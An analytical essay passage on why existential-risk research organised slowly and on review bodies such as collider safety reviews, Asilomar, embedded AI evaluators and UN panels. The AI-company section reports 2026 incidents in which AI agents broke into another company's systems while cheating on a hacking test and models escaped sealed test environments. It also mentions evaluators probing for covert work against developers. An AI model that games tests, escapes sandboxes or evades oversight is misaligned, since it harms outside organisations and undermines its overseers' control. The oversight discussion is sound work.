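Bostrom suggested in 2002 that scholars had neglected the subject partly because many of the worst risks come from technologies they had only recently begun to understand. In 2013 he added that support for research could not grow until someone had worked out the basic concepts. He also thought most of the large risks still lay many years ahead, so there had been little need for a general study.

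People had feared the end of the world long before 1945. Bostrom accepts that some who lived through plagues or saw comets may have been reasonable to fear it, given what they knew. People also took precautions, including prayer, sacrifice and the persecution of witches. The atomic bomb was different because the danger had a known physical cause and people could do something about it.

The newness of the threats explains well why engineered viruses and advanced AI received attention late, but it poorly explains the delay between 1945 and 2002, when many people believed that nuclear war could end humanity. Asteroids are much older than humanity. Only the evidence about them was new, and Congress acted on it quickly.

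The lack of a concept is a more promising explanation, but it nearly restates the problem, because it leaves open why nobody had formed the concept earlier. The concept was also not enough to organise the field. Asimov and Leslie had each written about many threats together without starting a field, and research grew slowly for most of the decade after Bostrom's first paper.

### A subject without a discipline

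A young researcher usually needs a department to hire them, a journal to publish them and an accepted method to follow. The study of existential risk had none of these in 2002. Bostrom feared that even new funding might go to minor risks that an established discipline could study with its usual methods, or to disasters that humanity would certainly survive.

Cost-benefit analysis, a standard method in economics, usually assumes that the probability of a loss falls very quickly as the loss gets larger, so analysts can safely ignore the most extreme cases. The economist Martin Weitzman argues that this assumption tends to fail for rare catastrophes whose probabilities are largely unknown. The probability of extreme losses then falls much more slowly, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

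Suppose the chance of a loss greater than L is 1/L, for any L above 1. A loss between 100 and 1,000 is then a tenth as likely as one between 10 and 100, but ten times as large on average. The two ranges therefore add the same amount to the expected loss, as does each further tenfold range. The total grows without limit unless the analyst sets a maximum loss, and the estimate then depends mainly on that maximum, which has the least evidence behind it.

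The three threats whose study was organised fit this explanation fairly well. Climate science also crosses disciplines, but each discipline could contribute measurements by its own methods, and governments already paid for weather services. Asteroids suited astronomers even better, because astronomers could count them and promise to find 90% by a certain date.

In an average century, an eruption large enough to cool the planet is hundreds of times as likely as an impact by a one-kilometre asteroid. The asteroid would probably do more damage, but research on eruptions has nothing like the budget or deadline of the asteroid surveys. Volcanology is a well-established discipline, so having experts is not enough to secure that kind of support. It may also help if an agency has a simple target that it can ask a government to fund.

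Some evidence also supports Bostrom's fear about easier risks. NASA is spending $1.6 billion on one telescope to look for asteroids, which are among the smallest risks on Ord's list. The telescope may still be worthwhile, because an asteroid could destroy a city without threatening humanity. But private donors have behaved differently, with effective altruists giving much of their money to work on AI, one of the hardest risks to estimate.

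### Who would pay for safety

Protection against existential catastrophe is a global public good. Nobody can be excluded from the benefit, so each country can leave others to pay for it. Economists expect such goods to be undersupplied, and Bostrom points out that most of the people who benefit from this one have not yet been born.

Suppose a country has 4% of the world's people, and people now alive are 1% of everyone who would benefit from some precaution. If everyone benefits equally, the country's living citizens receive 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.04% of the total benefit. A government that cared only about them would pay for the precaution only if its total benefit were at least 2,500 times its cost. Even a world government that cared only about living people would count just 1% of the benefit. Future people might be willing to pay enormous sums to exist, but they cannot pay anyone alive today.

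The United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, has paid for most of the search for asteroids, although this argument seems to predict that no country would search by itself. This is probably because even a small share of the benefit was worth more than the cost. Suppose that a one-kilometre asteroid would kill a tenth of the people in every country, and that the chance of such an impact is 1 in 5,000 per century. The expected loss is then about 6,800 American lives per century. Searching for a century at $4 million a year would cost $400 million. If this made it possible to prevent half of the expected deaths, each American life saved would cost about $118,000. American agencies often consider it worth spending more than $10 million to prevent one death. Deflecting an asteroid would cost much more than searching, but the country would almost certainly never have to do it.

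Public goods theory therefore predicts too little protection, but not necessarily none. Much depends on how many countries have to act. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids, while managing the climate requires most of the large economies to act. Giving up a dangerous line of research might require every state to take part, because one that continued could undo the efforts of all the others.

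In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) uses game theory to find out when countries will cooperate. Suppose ten countries would each lose $30 billion in a catastrophe, which they can prevent by spending $100 billion between them. If nine countries have each paid $10 billion, the tenth will pay the last $10 billion to avoid losing $30 billion. A treaty only has to assure each country that the others will pay too.

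Now suppose nobody knows how much is needed, and every amount up to $200 billion is equally likely. Each extra $1 billion a country spends lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, which is worth only $0.15 billion to that country. Each country therefore does better by paying nothing. If they all do so, the catastrophe is certain, even though every $1 billion spent would have been worth $1.5 billion to the ten countries together.

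Barrett (2013) concludes that climate treaties can easily work if countries know exactly where the dangerous threshold lies and have enough to gain from avoiding it. Countries do not know where the real climate's threshold lies. Barrett also ran a laboratory game designed like the Paris Agreement, in which players made public pledges and could see who had kept them. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, players pledged more under this design than without it, but contributed barely any more.

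The theory therefore gives a good explanation of why emissions are still high, but a weaker one of why so few people studied existential risk. Research is cheap, so a single rich donor could have paid for a research centre in 1960 without waiting for any government to agree.

### Very large numbers

Many psychologists have found that people's concern hardly increases with the size of a harm, a pattern called scope insensitivity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups of people how much they would pay to keep birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. But the survey described even the largest number as only about 2% of the birds, so some people may have thought all three losses were small.

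People can show a similar pattern with human lives. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. Participants required eleven times as many lives saved for the same grant, apparently because they thought about the proportion saved.

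The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, calls this kind of reaction "mass numbing". He also describes an "unavailability heuristic": people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can remember an example, and nobody remembers an event that has never happened. But Keller (2016), in *Assessing Risk in the Absence of Quantifiability*, cites a large literature finding that people tend to overestimate risks that are rare but vivid. Both effects may be real, since films and news about impacts on Jupiter can make an asteroid impact easy to imagine, while a slow loss of the ability to rebuild civilisation is hard to dramatise.

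Bostrom's suggestion that people avoid the subject because it is depressing looks weak for the same reason. Audiences have enjoyed stories about the end of the world since before anyone studied it scientifically. Six in ten Americans also say watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, yet in May 2025 only one full-time civil servant was overseeing the agency's planetary defence office.

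Scope insensitivity may explain the lack of a general category better than it explains the neglect of particular threats. The category matters most to people who, like Parfit, see a vast difference between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. Campaigners against nuclear weapons did not need to see that difference, because hundreds of millions of deaths were reason enough to campaign for arms control. Bostrom suspects that many of them would have cared about as much if they had been sure that a nuclear war would leave survivors. They therefore had little reason to ask what nuclear war had in common with asteroids.

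### No learning from failure

Societies usually get safer by learning from their mistakes. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and airlines change their procedures. Nobody could do this after human extinction, so people have to take the right precautions beforehand. Bostrom doubts that many institutions can do this, and warns that the attempt may backfire if governments use speculative dangers to justify aggression or restrictions on civil liberties.

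Wiener (2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with ordinary problems of shared resources. A village that overfishes its lake sees the catch fall and can agree on limits. With rare catastrophes, he thinks the central problem is that people can't learn from experience. He also lists "underdeterrence", the weakness of the usual legal threats. Courts can't make a company pay for a disaster if they no longer exist after it, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost far more than the company owns.

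But people have found substitutes for experiencing a catastrophe. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a nuclear war would be like, and the Cuban missile crisis showed how easily one might start. The impact on Jupiter let people see a collision without Earth being hit. In 2013 an asteroid only 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs, injuring more than 1,000 people. The following year a bill in Congress again called for a survey of the 140-metre objects.

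These warnings made people organise around one threat at a time. After the comet hit Jupiter, Congress asked for a search for asteroids and comets, not a study of everything that might end civilisation. Bostrom predicted that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might some day boost the general cause. COVID-19 was a modest test of this prediction. In 2020, research on pandemics grew while the field's total output fell.

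An asteroid impact or a nuclear war can happen on a small scale, but no small event would be an example of existential risk in general. This may be the best explanation for why a unified field took so much longer to form than the specialised ones. People had to start from an argument rather than an experience to see a common problem in a comet and a war. However, the explanation rests on only a few cases, and none of them shows what would have happened without a small event as a warning.

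### Stigma, values and money

H. G. Wells complained in 1897 that if a novelist described the extinction of humanity, every reviewer in London would call the theme impossible. Academics may have had a similar fear of looking foolish. The effect is hard to measure, because papers that people were too embarrassed to write leave no trace. Geologists' rejection of global catastrophes is some evidence that respectable opinion could delay a subject. But they changed their minds within about a decade of the Alvarez theory, so good evidence could overcome the stigma, though researchers on more speculative threats had no physical evidence comparable to an impact crater.

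Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has relied too much on the values of an unrepresentative minority. Most of its research takes place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some of its wealthy donors also have advisory roles. Scholars who disliked transhumanism, or who lived far from these places, might understandably have thought the field was not for them.

Dislike of the field cannot explain the delay before 2002, because the field did not yet exist. After that, the same donors may well have made it grow faster than it would have without them. Their influence better explains why the field stayed narrow than why it was slow to organise.

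The cases best support two explanations for the slow start, the lack of a discipline and the lack of any event that could represent the whole category. Free-riding and numbness to large numbers are real obstacles, but they did not prevent people from organising against asteroids and nuclear war.

### Whether one field is needed

The delay is a problem only if existential risk needed its own field, and one could argue that it did not. Astronomers know far more about asteroids than any philosopher does, epidemiologists know more about disease, and each group has its own data and standards. Someone who writes about ten threats will probably be an expert in one at most. On this view, anyone who wants a safer world should give the specialists more money.

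Bostrom's own work lends this some support. In 2002 he wrote that the danger of nuclear war was a well-recognised priority with a vast literature, and that he had nothing to add to it. The asteroid surveys also began without help from existential risk studies, and NASA had nearly finished its search for the largest objects before the field had more than a handful of researchers.

The usual reply is that no field is then responsible for some questions, such as those that fall between specialities. Posner (2008) finds it odd that people do not usually class an asteroid strike as an environmental catastrophe, although it would probably change the climate abruptly. An agency that protects the environment may therefore never consider it. Food production without sunlight fell into a similar gap, because it was not the main concern of the experts on any single disaster. The founding texts of existential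 risk studies directly inspired much of the research on it, which is probably the best evidence that a general field can produce useful work that specialists had missed.

Specialists also find it hard to compare threats. NASA's auditors can check whether a telescope is over budget, but it isn't their job to ask whether the same $1.6 billion would protect more people if spent on volcanoes or vaccines. An astronomer could ask, but would need to know a good deal about both, and might not want to find that the money would be better spent outside astronomy.

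The other gap is in the study of interactions between threats. An astronomer could have explained the 2013 Chelyabinsk meteor explosion within hours. If a similar explosion had occurred in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a frightened government might not have waited for an explanation. Judging that risk requires knowledge of radar, military procedure and the state of mind of a few officials, as well as asteroids.

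These replies justify having some people who work across the threats, but not necessarily many. Generalists depend on specialists for nearly all their facts, and a comparison between asteroids and engineered viruses is only as reliable as the weaker estimate. The case for a general field is therefore stronger when generalists raise questions that specialists had not considered than when they answer questions that specialists have already studied.

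## Institutions that join academics, technologists and governments

The specialists who best understand a dangerous experiment are often the ones who want to run it. Bostrom noted in 2002 that physicists had no regular system for reviewing experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth, and that the reviews they did arrange often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. He proposed a public watchdog with the authority to commission advance reviews of such experiments.

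The watchdog's main advantage would be that someone other than the laboratory would choose the reviewers. Bostrom did not suggest that it should be able to forbid an experiment. No country appears to have set one up for physics, so laboratories still organise their own reviews.

### How physicists reviewed their colliders

Colliders smash particles together at very high energies. A collision might conceivably produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of nuclear matter that could turn any matter it touched into more of itself. It might also produce a tiny black hole, which would sink to the centre of the Earth and start to swallow the planet. Bostrom accepted that both seemed impossible under the best current theories, but noted that physicists do such experiments because they don't know what will happen.

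In 1999 a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, caused public alarm. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger, and they found no reason to delay its start. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, published a similar review in 2008. Four of its five authors worked at CERN, but a committee of outside physicists checked the review and agreed with it.

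As with vacuum decay, the reviewers relied partly on the Earth's survival of high-energy cosmic rays, which are particles from space. This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates moves very fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas a collider's beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap for black holes in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast-moving black hole. If cosmic rays could make black holes that grew quickly enough to endanger the Earth, those black holes would have destroyed many of these stars long ago, but astronomers still see very old ones.

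Mangano worked at CERN, so this reassurance also came from someone with a stake in the result. But any astronomer could check it using public observations, and reviewers' independence matters less when other people can examine the evidence.

The reviewers were less convincing on how much risk is acceptable. A 1999 paper by three other physicists used astronomical evidence to limit the chance of a strangelet disaster to less than 1 in 50 million, and treated this as reassuring. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in 2004 what that limit allowed, with about six billion people alive:

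(2 × 10⁻⁸) × (6 × 10⁹) = 120 expected deaths

This is an upper limit, and theoretical arguments suggested the real danger was far smaller. Still, hardly anyone would consider an expected death toll of up to 120 low enough to approve an experiment. Physicists can estimate the chance of a disaster, but they have no special authority to decide what risk everyone else should accept. A watchdog could have set a limit on acceptable risk before anyone did the calculation.

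The courts did not take on this role either. In 2008, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit by two opponents of the Large Hadron Collider because the court had no jurisdiction.

### A philosopher, an astronomer and a software entrepreneur

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was founded in 2012. Physics Today (2026) names its founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create the internet telephone service Skype. Price later wrote that the idea began in a taxi in Copenhagen, when Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die from an accident involving artificial intelligence as from cancer or heart disease.

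The founders argued that new technologies might soon be able to cause human extinction. They accepted that the danger was hard to judge, but took this as a reason to study it, because so much was at stake. They proposed to direct a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and scientific reputation towards the problem. The reputation may have been as useful as the resources, since many academics still found the subject slightly absurd. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, and Tallinn brought money and contacts among the people building the technology.

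The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk still describes its work as a collaboration between disciplines and aims to build a worldwide community that includes academics and technologists. Its researchers produced much of the work that shapes the field, including the classification of disasters by Avin and colleagues. They also spent several years on the Science of Global Risk programme, trying to develop one systematic way to identify, understand and manage threats. Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, describes a book that came out of the programme, with contributors including volcanologists, lawyers, AI specialists and NASA's head of planetary defence.

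Beard helped to run the centre's research and is not a neutral source, but the list of contributors is good evidence that the centre can bring very different specialists together. It is much harder to tell whether this has made the world safer. The centre can't order anyone to do anything, and when a government adopts a policy that the centre's researchers recommended, others have usually recommended it too.

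The centre is still operating in late 2026, two years after its Oxford counterpart closed. It has a new director, S. M. Amadae, and the University of Cambridge announced in May that the centre had helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons. Few other institutions cover as many threats. The centre's conference this year focused on governance and included sessions on climate breakdown, AI and threats to health, according to C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*.

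The centre's independence is harder to judge. It belongs to a university, not a company, but Tallinn, one of its founders, was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies developing the most advanced AI. His investment doesn't show that he influenced any of the centre's findings, and founders who understand a technology well enough to fear it may be quite likely to invest in it.

### Biologists who paused their own work

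Biologists faced a similar conflict in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Most were molecular biologists, though a few lawyers and a group of journalists also came.

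Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to resume most of the work and to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and researchers would put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines worked because the institutes paid for much of the research and could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored them, but they did not bind private companies. As experiments continued without causing harm, the institutes relaxed the rules.

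Asilomar is often held up as a model. Senator Edward Kennedy called the effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out some of the questions that most concerned other people.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried another method in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the new research. The city halted the riskier work and appointed a board of local residents, none of whom did such research. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides and early in 1977 recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra precautions. Laypeople could evidently reach a sensible decision about a technical subject, but they had help from scientists who disagreed publicly.

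In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and mirror bacteria would use the forms that ordinary living things do not. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them either. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop them.

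Nobody could yet make a mirror organism, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try to make one, and that funders refuse to pay for the work, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. Their warning was more credible because one of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, where the main difficulty was deciding which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and could make long-lasting medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. But some of the same research could also bring a complete mirror cell closer. The warning has no legal force, so it depends on scientists and funders being willing to follow it. Voluntary restraint may be enough while the work is slow, expensive and confined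 to a few laboratories, but it would offer much less protection if making a mirror cell became cheap.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI companies have recently tried a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Two sets of incidents in 2026 increased the pressure for this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat in a hacking test. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems.

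In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". At the end of the month, leaders of six large technology companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the pledge is voluntary and that no uniform rules govern such evaluations.

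Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company lets outsiders examine unpublished information about safety and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but it cannot publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

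| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval but with redactions they can publicly challenge |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, is at the third level. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

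In early October, before offering these terms, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks whom Reuters cites in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

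In November 2026, METR published an outside study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. METR reported that it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. METR had the right to tell readers about these redactions.

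Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also said that the study had begun well before the September promise and was separate from it. His reason for secrecy is serious, but outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning the way an astronomer could check the argument about white dwarfs, so they have to trust METR.

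OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will study models during training, METR will look at their alignment and how OpenAI monitors them, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests.

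These investigations are useful, but the assessors have much less access than an employee does. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This could easily discourage employees from sharing bad news. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

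Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it has its own conflict of interest, but other critics reached similar conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. He still concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

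Money can also make evaluators less independent. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the AI business of Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It still needs the companies' permission to do the work, which may give them more influence over it than a fee would.

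Better access would not solve every problem, because the science of testing AI is immature. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. Time is also short. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers described the agents' results as often wrong or overconfident.

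### Whether technologists should help to write the rules

Critics can object that all these arrangements give technologists too much influence over the rules for their own work. Experts who take part in a review can decide which dangers count as realistic and which questions to leave out, as the organisers of Asilomar did. Such experts may be acting honestly, since a person who has spent years on a project has probably already concluded that it is worth doing.

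The usual reply is that outsiders don't know enough to find the danger. A simple model shows why both sides have a point. The chance that a review warns the public about a real danger is:

P(warning) = P(the reviewer notices it) × P(the reviewer reports it, having noticed)

Suppose an insider has a 90% chance of noticing the danger but only a 30% chance of then reporting it, while an outsider has a 30% chance of noticing it and a 90% chance of then reporting it. Each has a 27% chance of giving a warning. An outsider with good access might have an 80% chance of noticing and an 80% chance of then reporting, for a 64% chance of giving a warning. If the company halves either figure, by restricting access or controlling publication, that chance drops to 32%, only slightly above the insider's 27%.

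These numbers are invented, but they show why evaluators have fought for both access and the right to publish. They don't account for the need to convince people who cannot see the evidence behind a warning. Redactions make these people harder to convince, even when the evaluator is free to state a conclusion.

The reply about knowledge also applies only to questions of fact. Engineers may be the best judges of how a model or a microbe will behave, but Kent's calculation shows that technical skill does not settle how much danger is tolerable. Laypeople can decide that once they understand the facts, as the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did. Cremer and Kemp's proposed citizens' assemblies would separate the two tasks in much the same way. Their weakness is that the citizens would still need experts who do not depend on the industry, and for advanced AI there may be very few.

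### Panels that inform governments

Governments also need technical advice that does not come from companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) brings together the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. Countries that met at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for this series of reports. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content.

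This arrangement gives governments a reason to read the report without letting them rewrite it. Because it gives the experts no access to the companies' internal work, they mostly depend on published research and what companies choose to disclose, and could miss a danger that appears only in an unreleased model.

According to the United Nations, its General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025, and the panel has 40 members. They come from every region, and some are from small states such as Saint Kitts and Nevis. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The founding resolution restricts the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes some of the uses most likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

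The preliminary report appeared on 1 July, and the first full report is due in 2027. The panel has already warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's abilities, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel represents far more of the world than the evaluators in California, but it probably knows much less about what happens in their offices.

The General Assembly set up another scientific panel in December 2024, to study the effects of nuclear war. It should also report in 2027. Three nuclear-armed states, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, voted against creating it. Neither this panel nor the one on AI has the task of studying how AI might make a nuclear war more likely, or of comparing the two dangers.

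### Official assessments of many threats

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The assessment must cover pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and new technologies. The two officials must also prepare a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and test it in an exercise.

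The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition excludes a permanent world tyranny and an unrecoverable collapse that left survivors. The exclusion matters less in practice because the Act also covers events that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide. Officials can work on both kinds of risk without having to decide what humanity's potential is.

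RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published the first assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Henry Willis and colleagues examined six threats, including one new technology, AI. They concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. Like researchers on systemic risk, they also pointed to interactions between the threats and to weak international coordination.

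The assessment shows that a government can commission a serious study of these threats together. But it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results, and the law requires a new one only every ten years. For AI at least, a ten-year-old assessment would be nearly useless, since neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI existed ten years before Congress passed the Act.

National risk registers come out more often, but they look at a shorter period. The British government has published one since 2008, based on a secret assessment. The 2023 edition covered 89 risks, from heatwaves to attacks on infrastructure. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and estimate its probability over the next two years for malicious risks, or five years for others. They then place it on scales of likelihood and impact.

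These scales suit ordinary emergencies much better than existential risks. The lowest likelihood band covers everything with a chance below 0.2%. A one-kilometre asteroid impact has a chance of about 1 in 100,000 in an average five-year period, but would share this band with events nearly 200 times as likely. The highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000 people in the United Kingdom, so a disaster that killed 2,000 would get the same score as one that killed the whole population.

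A government could fix this by adding higher bands and longer periods to the register, but an official who plans for next winter's floods may reasonably doubt that the change would help. Emergency services are the register's main users, and they need it to decide what to prepare for. Preparing for extreme cases, such as by securing food for a year without harvests, depends more on having a budget and a responsible department than on adding another entry to the register.

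### A standing panel and the power to act

| Design | Independence | Access to technical facts | Threats covered | How it can change behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider reviews | Weak, since laboratories chose the reviewers | Very good | One experiment | Advice to the laboratory |
| Cambridge centre | Fairly good, though it needs donors | Mostly published work | Many | Research and persuasion |
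| Asilomar | Weak, since biologists judged their own field | Very good | One technology | Funders adopted its principles |
| Warning on mirror life | Mixed, though some gave up their own projects | Very good | One technology | Persuading scientists and funders |
| International AI Safety Report | Good, since experts control the content | Mostly published work | One technology | Advice to governments |
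| UN panel on AI | Good on paper, but new | Mostly published work | One technology | Advice to governments |
| METR at Anthropic | Mixed, since the company grants the access | Very good | One company | Publishing its conclusions |
| RAND assessment | Fairly good, though the government paid for it | Good | Six threats | Advice to Congress and officials |

The institutions with the best access usually have the narrowest scope, because laboratories and companies admit outsiders for a particular purpose. Broader institutions mostly work from published evidence. None can directly stop a dangerous project. The Asilomar conference came closest to having real power, but only because an agency that funded the research adopted its principles.

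A standing international panel on all global catastrophic risks would fill one of these gaps. It could use the reports on single threats, look for interactions between those threats, and reassess the risks every few years. The climate panel is a precedent, and the hazard study by the UN and the International Science Council suggests that the expertise exists. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a report on global risks every five years and an emergency platform that would bring governments, companies and scientists together in a major crisis. In 2024 member states asked him to develop procedures for convening such platforms, but did not create a permanent institution for them.

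Such a panel would have to decide how much control to give governments. In the climate panel, government representatives approve the summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later, but each government can try to weaken the text. If the subject were nuclear war, the governments with the most to hide would be among those approving the text. If the experts kept full control, as they do in the International AI Safety Report, governments would find the findings easier to ignore. I would still prefer expert control, because a weak text is not much use as a warning, even if everyone has approved it.

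The panel would also need technical facts that companies and armies keep secret and would not hand over on request. A treaty might oblige states to admit inspectors, as some arms control treaties do, but states would have to agree that the danger was serious before they gave up secrecy, and they may need the inspectors' findings to convince them. Embedded evaluators could help by showing on a small scale that outsiders can examine sensitive work without leaking it.

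Advice is enough only if those who receive it are willing to act. Bostrom argued in 2002 that the cost of reducing existential risk should ideally be shared fairly by all people, but he doubted that every country would join in, and a single refusal might be enough to cause disaster. He therefore thought that a powerful state or a coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused regulation. The force should be no more than was needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and the state or coalition might even compensate the people of the country it attacked.

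The argument is hard to dismiss if the danger is certain, but it rarely would be. In 2003 a US-led coalition invaded Iraq, largely because of weapons of mass destruction that the country turned out not to have. UN inspectors already there had found no stockpiles and had asked for a few more months.
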